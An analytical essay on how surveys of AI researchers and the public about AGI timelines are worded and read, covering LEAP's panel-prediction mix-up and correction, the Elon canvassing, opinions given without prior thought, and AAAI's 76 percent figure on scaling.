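The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats, so the gap between 17 and 34 years means that many people would have given a different forecast if they had received the other version. The format would not matter if AI researchers already had a fixed date for HLMI in mind. Because each respondent saw only one format, the survey does not show any individual giving contradictory answers.

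Adamczewski acknowledges that, given such effects, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. In his combined forecast, the middle half of respondents give between a 1 and a 60 percent chance of full automation by 2048. That range reflects both real differences between people and the use of different questions and formats, which lead similar people to give different numbers. He combines the answers anyway because he thinks a usable result requires it.

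Respondents may still hold a view, but one less precise than the answer they are asked to give. A researcher might think that HLMI is likely within a working lifetime and unlikely within a few years. That view rules out many answers but is consistent with both 17 years and 34. The response format then influences which number the researcher gives, much as Tourangeau and Rasinski's account of answers produced on the spot would predict.

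Only 7.6 percent of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. If the rest are mostly working out a number while answering, the response format should affect their answers much more than those of the 7.6 percent. The team has published its anonymised data, which may be enough to test this.

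## Asking people to predict a panel instead of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute wants to measure how accurate the members of its LEAP panel are, and it offers prizes for accuracy. This is hard to do with a forecast that AI progress will be "rapid" by 2030, because informed people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast it was. On some vague subjects, the institute therefore asks members to make a panel prediction, which is a forecast of what the panel itself will later say. The panel's votes can be counted even if people never agree on how fast AI progressed. The institute's 2022 tournament similarly asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so the answer depended on one person's judgment.

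Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report LEAP's first three waves. They settle questions with published data where they can, such as ride-hailing companies' reports for a question about driverless taxis. Three of their 18 questions instead depend on a future vote of the panel. Two of those are about opinion anyway, such as what share of expert panelists will agree at the end of 2030 that shallow reasoning is a serious limitation of AI. The third, on the general pace of progress, led to a public dispute and a correction.

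### Slow, moderate or rapid

In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and it can draft novels that mainstream publishers would release after normal editing. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and an ability counts only if it is reliable and costs no more than a human professional.

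The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". It plans to resolve the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar one, which scenario fits best. On average, experts predicted that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and 28 percent "slow", which leaves 49 percent for "moderate". Superforecasters predicted 14 percent for "rapid", and the public predicted 26 percent.

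An expert who answered 23 was predicting that 23 of every 100 panelists would choose "rapid". But in the version released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely mirroring the rapid scenario. Their footnotes instead described the question as one about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, while the appendices described it correctly. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally gave a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario without mentioning that it only had to be the closest match of the three.

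### Three questions with three answers

The blogger titotal took the mistake apart in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), with an example of one imaginary panelist. This panelist gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. If progress is rapid, the panelist thinks there is a 90 percent chance that "rapid" will win the vote. If it isn't, there is still a 20 percent chance that "rapid" will win, because the panel is fallible and leans slightly towards seeing rapid progress. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then:

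0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

The answer is about 36 percent, well above the panelist's own 23 percent. There would be a gap even without the lean. If the panel is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, the answer is still 28 percent, because the panelist thinks rapid progress is unlikely, which makes the panel more likely to report it wrongly than to miss it.

titotal adds that the two numbers agree only if the panelist thinks the panel can't be wrong. That is slightly too strong, since the two kinds of error can cancel out. A panel that misses rapid progress 10 percent of the time and wrongly reports it 3 percent of the time would bring the answer back to 23 percent. But someone reading the results has no way of knowing what each respondent assumed about the panel. Working backwards, a respondent who shared the imaginary panelist's view of the panel and gave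 a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" verdict would personally give rapid progress a chance of only about 4 percent.

LEAP asked for a share of votes rather than either of these probabilities, and the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. titotal supposes a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will choose it if not. The panelist must give one number without knowing whether progress will be rapid.

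| Number predicted | Expected error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (23% of the panel) | 8.3 | 298 |
| 21.3 (37%) | 12.8 | 230 |
| 49 (86%) | 27.7 | 998 |

If the penalty is the size of the error, the panelist's best answer is 13, the number of votes in the more likely outcome. If the penalty is the square of the error, large errors count for much more, and the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two vote counts, which is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3. titotal's post gives 11 and 20, but its own inputs lead to 13 and 21.3.

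Under the first rule, a reader can infer very little from the answer about what the panelist believes. The answer stays at 13 whether they give rapid progress a 1 percent chance or a 49 percent chance, and jumps to 49 once the chance passes 50 percent. It is a coincidence that 13 of 57 is also 23 percent, the same as the panelist's belief. Under the squared rule, the answer rises steadily with the belief. According to titotal, LEAP uses the squared rule for this question, which makes 37 percent the best answer.

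| What someone might ask | Answer in titotal's example |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% if the penalty is squared error, 23% if it is plain error |

The institute's first reading would have been correct in one case, where a panelist expects everyone to vote the same way and to be right, so that "rapid" gets either all of the votes or none. Under squared error, that panelist's best prediction is their own probability that the rapid scenario will be the best match, 23 percent. But another panelist could be certain that AI in 2030 will be near the top of the moderate scenario, and expect 23 percent of the panel to round it up to "rapid". This panelist also answers 23 percent, yet gives the rapid scenario no chance of being the best match.

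As titotal points out, few people are likely to work through any of this in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions fill most of three pages, and the question comes before them. The instructions also tell panelists to select the scenario that "best represents your views", which asks for a personal opinion rather than a prediction about the panel. David Mathers, a forecaster who took part, later said in an online discussion that he had misunderstood what the percentages measured, and took this as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. At least one of the published explanations gives a personal probability of AGI by the end of 2030 without mentioning how the panel will vote. The 23 percent therefore probably combines answers to different questions, in unknown proportions.

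### The dispute over the missing option

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem before titotal did, and made two other criticisms of the same question. Bouchard first objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), that panelists had no option below "slow". Bouchard thought that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress, and that calling it slow could draw people's estimates upwards. In Bouchard's view, a better lowest option would be one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

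Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP report, replied that the phrase "best matching" already covers slower worlds, because a panelist who sees almost no progress can still pick "slow" as the nearest description. The institute had wanted a short question about the middle of the range, and other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress. He also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued from the results that if panelists had found "slow" wildly optimistic, they would surely have predicted that it would get far more than 28 percent of the votes. He conceded that an option for progress "falling behind all of the three scenarios" might have helped.

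Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a wording effect from one version of a question. If 95 percent of the predicted votes had gone to "slow", a defender could have said that the framing hadn't swayed panelists, so a defender could have cited either a high or a low share as evidence that nothing was wrong.

Tereick's argument has some merit for panelists who firmly expected stagnation. They would have put most of the votes on "slow", and the average suggests that there weren't many of them. The argument is much weaker for panelists without a firm expectation, who are the most likely to take their cue from the scale. The "best matching" wording makes the three options logically complete, but it doesn't stop the scale from influencing these panelists.

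Bouchard's evidence that the "slow" scenario is too fast is also limited. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, later than the scenario's 2030. But the scenario sets an easier standard, since its robots only have to manage a few chores in some homes, with human help.

To test whether the missing option matters, the institute could give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI in 2030 is hardly better than in 2025. Votes for the new option should come almost entirely from "slow", since anyone who expects more progress has no reason to switch. If the predicted share for "rapid" also fell, the range of options would be influencing the answers.

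### What the institute corrected

Bouchard's complaint about the missing words "best matching" was the easiest to resolve. A 23 percent chance that "rapid" is the closest of three descriptions is a weaker claim than a 23 percent chance that the rapid scenario comes true, because the world could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to "moderate". Murphy agreed and promised to restore the words.

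On vote shares, Bouchard observed that someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of panelists will choose "slow" should answer 30, and so should someone who is 99 percent sure. Likewise, a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. The point applies to people who answer with the single outcome they find most likely. A panelist who averages over several possible outcomes does use probabilities, but you can't work out those probabilities from the answer without knowing the outcomes.

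Murphy at first defended calling the results probabilities. After an exchange with titotal, the institute changed the wording, and by 2 December 2025 the report said that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to its announcement. An automatically generated summary in the comments below *Introducing LEAP* still gives the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance.

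The institute used the figure to show that its experts expect slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies do, and the corrected figure still partly supports this. Suppose a panelist thought rapid progress at least as likely as not, but expected only 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". Even if the panelist expected nobody to choose "rapid" wrongly, they would have to expect at most 46 percent of colleagues to recognise rapid progress when it came. It is hard to believe that a panelist would expect so few to recognise AI that surpasses the best human workers. So the average expert very probably thought rapid progress by 2030 less likely than not, though how much less likely is unclear.

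Ezra Karger, another author, told titotal that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but replied that only a handful of the questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that people often quote a single striking figure from a report.

### The case for scoring, and its cost

Karger also defended predicting a panel. A stubborn panelist, Bob, might call progress "rapid" whatever happens. His own verdict would be useless, but he may still predict his colleagues' answers well, and the institute can reward him for getting them right. The institute can't score a direct question about the pace of progress this way, because in 2030 people may disagree about the answer.

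titotal's reply was that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Two people might both give a 50 percent chance that the panel will choose "rapid". One thinks rapid progress is an even bet and trusts the panel to recognise it. The other thinks the panelists will vote more or less at random, and may have any opinion at all about AI.

In the same wave, the institute asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would equal that of technologies or events such as the credit card, electricity or the Industrial Revolution. It told panelists that it would never settle this question, because it was inherently subjective, and offered prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead. It could have asked directly about the pace of progress in the same way and kept the prediction of the vote as a separate question.

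titotal recommends something close to this. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that each will get the most votes, and finally the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if progress really is rapid. An analyst could then see how far each person trusts the panel. titotal considers the last two items scoreable, but the final one is doubtful, since scoring it requires someone to decide whether progress was in fact rapid.

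Predictions about other people's answers can also encourage honesty. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Drazen Prelec, who devised a method called the Bayesian truth serum for questions whose true answer nobody can check. Each respondent gives a personal answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions and for giving a personal answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of people choose "rapid" and the group had predicted 20 percent, those who chose it gain points. If the group had predicted 35 percent, they would lose points.

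The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who sincerely believes progress was rapid will tend to expect that view to be more common than other people predict, and so expects to score best by stating it. Prelec showed that under certain assumptions, honesty is the best strategy for each person as long as everyone else is honest. The institute intends to use some method of this kind for the 2030 vote. However, the method needs both an opinion and a prediction from each person, and the 2025 question collected only the prediction.

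### The 2026 question about AGI

A survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 used the same three scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, rather than for shares of a vote. The average probability for "rapid" was 14.0 percent among economists, 12.6 percent among superforecasters and 18.1 percent among the public. In their introduction, Karger and colleagues call these numbers each respondent's probability that the world will end up in each scenario. Asking for probabilities removes the confusion between shares and probabilities, but this description still treats the panel's verdict as the actual outcome.

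LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, applied the same approach to AGI. Forecasting Research asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than 90 percent of their peers, by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
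- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most panelists will agree before 2100. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

This is a better question than the one from 2025. Respondents give a probability, and the definition is far more exact than "rapid progress", so the panel has less room to get the verdict wrong. But the panel may still not agree at the time AGI arrives. Panelists may take years to accept that a system beats strong professionals in every desk job, or a few impressive products may convince them too early. A respondent who expects a five-year delay would give a date five years later than their own date for AGI.

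The institute's text correctly describes the result as a forecast of what most panelists will agree on, but the heading above it leaves out the panel and gives a median forecast that AGI itself "will occur by 2050". The institute had corrected the same mistake in the 2025 report half a year earlier.

The heading also omits the condition attached to the year. The median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which experts give a probability of 80 percent. The chance of agreement is therefore about 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent by 2050 and about 0.8 × 75 = 60 percent by 2065, and a straight line between the two reaches 50 percent in 2057 or 2058. These figures combine medians from separate answers, so they are only a rough guide to what any single expert thinks. Still, reading "by 2050" as an even chance of AGI by then puts the date seven or eight years too early, before allowing for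 any difference between the panel's verdict and the truth.

A footnote to the post's introduction defines AGI differently, as arriving in the first year that a commercial system does better than the best human at nearly all kinds of non-physical work. Beating the best human is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation, so it isn't clear which standard AI would meet first. The footnote also leaves out the panel. The post doesn't explain these differences, and a reader who relies on the footnote would apply the 2050 date to a different event from the one in the main text.

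The case for scoreable questions is weaker for 2050 and 2065 than it was for 2030. The institute planned to run LEAP's monthly waves through 2028. To score these later forecasts, someone would have to assemble a new panel decades from now, and its members might judge quite differently from the people today's experts had in mind.

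## What can be inferred from an answer given without reasons

LEAP collects written explanations with its forecasts, so an analyst who wonders what a number means can often look it up. The Elon University canvassing has nothing like this for AGI. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, describe how their research centre sent an online questionnaire to some 2,000 technologists, academics, executives and campaigners in October 2023 and encouraged them to share the link. They call the exercise non-scientific. Of the 328 people who answered any of it, 231 answered three questions about AGI. Two of them asked how likely something was:

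| Answer | Scientists will agree by 2040 that AGI has been achieved | AGI could one day, probably after 2040, threaten humanity's existence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 16% |
| Somewhat likely | 26% | 32% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 24% | 21% |
| Very unlikely | 25% | 25% |
| Don't know | 6% | 5% |

The other question asked respondents how they felt about the progress they expected towards AGI by 2040. Of those who answered, 37 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, 39 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 7 percent were neither.

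On the question about scientific consensus, 49 percent chose an "unlikely" answer and 45 percent a "likely" one, a difference of about nine people. Imagining the Digital Future calls the results on all three questions a nearly even split, but this is wrong for the question about feelings, where concerned answers outnumbered excited ones by more than two to one. Even on consensus, 44 percent chose "very likely" or "very unlikely", so the close totals do not mean that each respondent saw the chances as roughly even.

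The centre did not ask for explanations, and it states that "no written qualitative data specific to AGI was gathered".

Explanations are especially necessary here because of how the question is worded. Like LEAP's panel predictions, the question about consensus is about what other people will say, so someone who expects AGI in 2036 followed by ten years of argument should answer "unlikely". The printed question also doesn't define AGI. A summary report by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) describes AGI as computing that could perform "any intellectual task that a human can". The centre's web page describes it more loosely, as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks. The page then includes a question about whether AGI can be in wide use around the world by 2040, which was not one of the three questions.

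Respondents did write about AI in general. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) published answers from 166 people to a question about how AI will have changed life by 2040, and it reports that for many of them AI "going rogue" was not the first concern. Those answers can't replace the missing explanations. The figures imply that at least 69 of the 231 people who answered the AGI questions also wrote an answer to this one, but as many as 162 may have written nothing. A person's first concern is also weak evidence of what they think is likely after 2040.

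Even an answer that seems to bear directly on AGI can be misleading. In one of the shorter replies that the Imagining the Digital Future Center printed, a research analyst expects uncontrollable AI to kill everyone by 2040. This person seems to think AGI is near, but could consistently have called a scientific consensus by 2040 unlikely, because scientists might not survive long enough to reach one.

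### The argument and its premises

The case against reading reasons into such answers is short:

1. People can reach the same answer for different reasons.
2. The survey records the answer and not the reason.
3. So the answer alone does not identify the reason.

Three invented respondents, Ruth, Omar and Ines, show how this works. All three tick "very unlikely" for AGI by 2040.

| | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
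|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Present systems can't learn on the job, and fixing that will take decades | Governments will ban the largest AI projects after a serious accident | Nothing counts as AGI until it can do all that a person can, including raising a child |
| Expects AI able to do most desk jobs by 2040 | No | No | Yes |
| Would change the answer if | A system learned a new trade by practising it | The ban collapsed | The question defined AGI as desk work |

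If a labour ministry took the three answers as a sign that office jobs are safe, it would be right about what Ruth expects but badly wrong about Ines. Omar answered "very unlikely" only because he expects AI to be regulated, so legislators who cited his answer as a reason not to regulate it would remove his reason for giving that answer.

For the argument to work, the first premise must mean that several reasons were common among the people who actually answered, not just that different reasons are possible. If everyone who doubted AGI by 2040 were known to doubt it for Ruth's reason, the answer would be enough to identify the reason. The premise is easy to believe for the Elon question, which lacks a definition and refers to consensus, but it is still an assumption about the respondents.

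The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because an answer can still be evidence about reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Let T stand for holding Ruth's technical view, R for holding Omar's view about regulation, and U for answering "unlikely". Then, for a respondent who holds one view or the other:

P(T given U) / P(R given U) = [P(T) / P(R)] × [P(U given T) / P(U given R)]

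Someone who has technical doubts and someone who expects a ban would both almost certainly answer "unlikely", so the last fraction is close to 1 and the answer barely changes the odds. An analyst who assumed at the start that technical doubts are three times as common as expectations of a ban will still think so after reading the results, and may mistake that assumption for a finding. By the same formula, the answer counts heavily against the view that undisputed AGI will arrive by 2030, because hardly anyone who expects that would tick "unlikely".

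A total tells us even less about respondents' reasons than a single answer does. The 49 percent could be mostly people with technical doubts, mostly people who expect a ban, or any mixture of the two. If the centre repeated the question and got 49 percent again, half the technical doubters might have changed their minds while an equal number of people had started to expect a ban.

Someone who only wants to know how many of these experts think a consensus by 2040 is unlikely can ignore this, but it matters to anyone trying to explain the number or decide how a new event should change it.

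### Inferring reasons from patterns of answers

Several answers from the same person may reveal reasoning that a single answer cannot. Omar would probably also predict strict AI laws, and Ines would probably expect large changes in office work. By including questions on both topics, researchers could tell the two apart without asking them to explain their answers.

In the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 percent against 1) and less likely to name hype (2 percent against 10). They were also more likely to name privacy (5 percent against 2).

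Respondents' worries differ by their answer to the inevitability question, which would not happen if they had answered at random. Answering "inevitable" also does more than express enthusiasm for AI. If it only did that, people who gave that answer should be less worried about existential risk than others, but they are more worried.

At least four explanations remain:

- Expecting AGI makes people think about how it could go wrong.
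- People first meet the arguments about existential risk, and those arguments convince them that AGI is coming.
- Colleagues, reading or field of work shape both opinions, and neither opinion affects the other.
- People who distrust talk of AGI show that distrust twice, by rejecting the statement and by naming hype.

All four explanations predict the same percentages. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that their test, which checks whether two percentages differ by more than chance would explain, doesn't establish causality. But in the same sentence they make a causal claim, writing that the gap on privacy shows how different visions of AI's future "shape present-day concerns".

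A respondent's main worry is also a fairly good clue to their view of AGI. Believers make up 51 percent of respondents, but roughly 84 percent of those who named existential risk or alignment and only about 17 percent of those who named hype. However, 95 percent of believers named something other than existential risk or alignment, so a researcher's belief that AGI is inevitable is very weak evidence of what worries them most, and even weaker evidence of why they expect it.

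A trait that correlates with respondents' forecasts need not be a reason for them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest. Nobody would give their place of study as a reason for a forecast. It must stand in for something else, perhaps what their colleagues believe, but the correlation doesn't show what.

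More elaborate statistics don't reveal respondents' reasons either. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups with similar patterns of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. This grouping is more informative than an average, which would have placed these people near the middle with those who see little of either. But it still only describes what people think, and Bao and colleagues themselves concluded that surveys should include open-ended questions.

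The published totals for the Elon canvassing list each question separately, so readers can't tell how respondents' answers to one question relate to their answers to another. The 45 percent who expect a consensus on AGI by 2040 might all be among the 48 percent who think an existential risk is likely, or the two groups might not overlap at all.

Changing the question is a better way to find reasons without asking for them. The centre could have told a random half of its respondents to assume that no government restricts AI before 2040. If the share answering "unlikely" had then fallen from 49 percent to 40, expected regulation would account for about 9 points of the original figure. The centre could have tested a definition limited to desk work in the same way. This method would show how much each consideration matters in the group, though not any individual's reason, with far less guesswork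 than a correlation.

### Respondents who had no view beforehand

The argument so far depends on respondents having had reasons for their answers, but some may have had no opinion before they read the question and may have made one up to fill in the box.

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been slowly changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but the differences were about the same. Converse concluded that a minority held stable opinions and that the rest answered more or less by chance, and he called their answers non-attitudes.

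On a yes-or-no question, about half of the people who answer at random will repeat their previous answer. So if 30 percent of respondents switch sides between interviews and nobody has really changed their mind, about 60 percent are answering at random. This estimate is weak because it assumes that a changed answer means no opinion. According to Tourangeau and Rasinski, someone with a real but mixed attitude may also answer differently on different days, depending on which considerations come to mind.

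People sometimes give opinions on things that don't exist. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about an invented "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion. The share fell to around one in ten when interviewers offered a "no opinion" option before asking. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a further experiment with three invented issues and concluded that much of the effect came from pressure to answer, which depended on how interviewers put the question and handled "don't know".

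In a British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a non-existent issue, especially if they had just been asked about their interest. People who knew more about politics were less likely to do so. This difference between interest and knowledge matters for surveys about AGI, because many people follow AI news closely without ever having thought about when machines will match humans. A respondent who claims to be interested in AI may feel more pressure to give a date.

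The Elon split on a consensus could have come from guessing. The four substantive answers drew 19, 26, 24 and 25 percent. If the roughly 217 people who chose one of them had ticked boxes at random, the spread would have been at least this uneven about four times in ten. So we can't tell from this question's totals alone whether the experts disagreed or guessed. The other two questions make guessing less plausible, because people who ticked at random would have done so on all three. On existential risk, random ticking would produce a spread as uneven as the real one less than one time in a hundred, and the answers about feelings are even more lopsided.

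Public polls on AGI dates are more prone to this problem. In a 2023 poll of American adults, the median forecast was two years for AGI and five years each for "human-level AI" and "superintelligence". The pollsters defined none of these terms. Researchers usually treat AGI as at least human-level, so it is odd to expect it three years before human-level AI. It is just as odd to expect superintelligence, which would far exceed humans, as soon as human-level AI. Many respondents may have reacted to the sound of unfamiliar words. Or they may have taken "general" to mean versatile, which fairly described where chatbots were heading in 2023. In that case, their opinion was sensible but concerned something other than what researchers call AGI.

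Many people decline to guess when a poll lets them. In October 2023, Elon University polled 1,021 American adults, of whom 32 percent had heard or read a lot about AI, 59 percent a little and 9 percent nothing. Asked whether people can design AI programs that consistently make decisions in people's best interest in complex situations, 31 percent said yes, 31 percent said no and 38 percent said they were not sure. Without the last option, many of that 38 percent would probably have picked a side, and the public would have looked divided into two camps. A poll that asks when AGI will arrive should offer "I have no idea" as an answer and report how many people choose it.

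### Researchers who had thought little about it

AI researchers know much more about the subject than the public does, but many have not spent much time on AGI. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey chose one of five options to describe how much thought they had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The options ran from "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal".

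The survey also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to AI Impacts, respondents who had thought about the social impacts "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. Katja Grace uses this to answer the objection that people already worried about AI took the survey in large numbers and raised the result. Her answer is a good one, because the median stays at 5 percent when respondents who had thought more about the social impacts are excluded.

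The agreement on 5 percent could mean that the figure is a considered judgement and the view is robust. Researchers who know how AI systems work may be able to see a real but modest danger without reading the literature on it, and people who have read a great deal arrive at something similar. But 5 percent could also be a default, a number people choose when something seems unlikely but too serious to dismiss. The college graduates in the earlier experiment on percentages and odds also gave a median of 5 percent, for extinction from any cause.

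Equal medians are weak evidence of equal views. Five people who all answer 5 percent have the same median as five who answer 0, 1, 5, 30 and 60. In the full sample, answers to the most general version of the question had a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle half spanned 19 percentage points. So 5 percent is not a default for everyone, though it might still be one for many of those who had thought least.

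Among people who had thought more, the median for extinction or similar was 9 percent. One table in the survey paper seems to show a far larger gap on a related question about "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI, where 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. But the next table gives a median of 5 percent for people who had thought more. If that is right, at least half of them answered 5 percent or less, so the 71 percent can't be correct. It was probably swapped with the 41 percent printed above it for "extremely good" outcomes. Swapping them back makes the gap 41 to 34, which also fits the 38 percent that Grace and colleagues report for the whole sample. More thought would then go with a modest rise in concern instead of a doubling.

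The survey randomly varied the wording of its extinction question, which allows a better test of the two readings. One version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or something similar. Another asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Yet the narrower event received a median answer of 10 percent, against 5 percent for the broader one, and a mean of 19.4 percent, against 16.2 percent. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of this size, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same reversal.

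Neither a settled view nor a default number explains why respondents gave the narrower event a higher probability. People with a settled view would have given it the same probability as the broader event or a lower one, and people with a default number would have answered 5 percent both times. Respondents seem instead to have worked out an estimate as they read, and to have found disaster easier to imagine when the question described how it might happen. If so, the 5 percent reflects some real thinking about AI, but they did that thinking during the survey and it depended on how the question was worded.

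The published medians for each level of prior thought combine the different versions of the question, so they don't show whether the reversal is strongest among people who had thought least. A future edition of the survey could also ask the same people for the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century, which astronomers put far below one in a thousand. Respondents who answer 5 percent to that question too are probably giving a default answer.

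## The finding that 76 percent doubt scaling will produce AGI

In March 2025, AAAI reported that 76 percent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. News sites ran headlines about a dead end and a wrong path, and people have since cited the figure as proof that experts doubt today's AI. Like the answers on AGI in the Elon canvassing, the figure came with no explanation of respondents' reasons.

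### The question and who answered it

AAAI reports the result in a single sentence, which also suggests "doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient" for general intelligence. That goes beyond what the respondents said. Someone can think scaling today's methods won't be enough and still expect the same paradigm, neural networks trained on large amounts of data, to reach AGI after a few more inventions.

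The sentence also combines two answers, "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If 70 percent chose the first and 6 percent the second, most respondents had moderate doubts, but the reverse would mean that most had nearly ruled the idea out. It doesn't show how the other 24 percent divided between people who thought scaling would probably work and people who were undecided.

The same chapter also covers policy. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82 percent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. The second figure doesn't show that respondents expect AGI, since a person who thinks it impossible can still have a view on who should control it if it were developed.

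It is unclear how many people the 76 percent represents. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* both apply it to all 475 people who took the survey, which would make 361 doubters. But respondents chose which themes to answer, and the response rates for three other themes were 31 percent (AI with a physical body), 36 percent (public perceptions of AI) and just over 55 percent (reasoning). If the rate for AGI was in that range, between about 147 and 261 people answered, and between 112 and 199 of them were doubters. Neither outlet reports how many people answered the AGI section, so applying the 76 percent to all 475 is unsupported.

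People who choose a topic may also differ from those who skip it. The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns readers about this self-selection, as does the chapter on physical AI. If 190 people answered the AGI questions and the other 285 would have split evenly, the figure for all 475 would be 60 percent instead of 76. It would fall below half only if fewer than a third of those who skipped the topic shared the doubts. So a majority of the 475 probably shared them, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

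Academics made up 67 percent of the whole sample and corporate researchers 19 percent. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggests that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work for the companies investing in them. If he is right, a survey with few company researchers will show more doubt than there is in the field as a whole.

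### What "scaling up current AI approaches" covers

In the narrowest sense, scaling means using the same method with more data, computing power and parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns). In 2022, a team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, wrote that a highly adaptable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of building AGI from systems of AI agents, quotes this as an opposing view. It accepts that scaling works but argues that each further increase brings a smaller gain.

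Other respondents may have been thinking specifically of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the methods developers now use to improve them. These methods include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and giving a model more computing time to reason before it answers. It isn't clear that the second method counts as scaling. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, presents it as a cheaper alternative to scaling, but it also uses more computing power, only at a later stage.

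The broadest reading covers every method in use, including some the public seldom hears about. Many of AAAI's members work on symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Scientific American describes as reliably solving olympiad problems, combines a neural network with symbolic methods. A researcher who thinks AGI needs that combination could answer "likely" if they count hybrids as a current approach, and "unlikely" if they take the phrase to mean chatbots.

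Suppose a respondent named Jonas has settled views on all of this:

| What Jonas takes the phrase to cover | His probability that scaling it yields AGI | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs with unchanged methods | 5% | Very unlikely |
| Language models, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | 30% | Unlikely |
| Everything in use, including tools, teams of agents and symbolic solvers | 65% | Likely |

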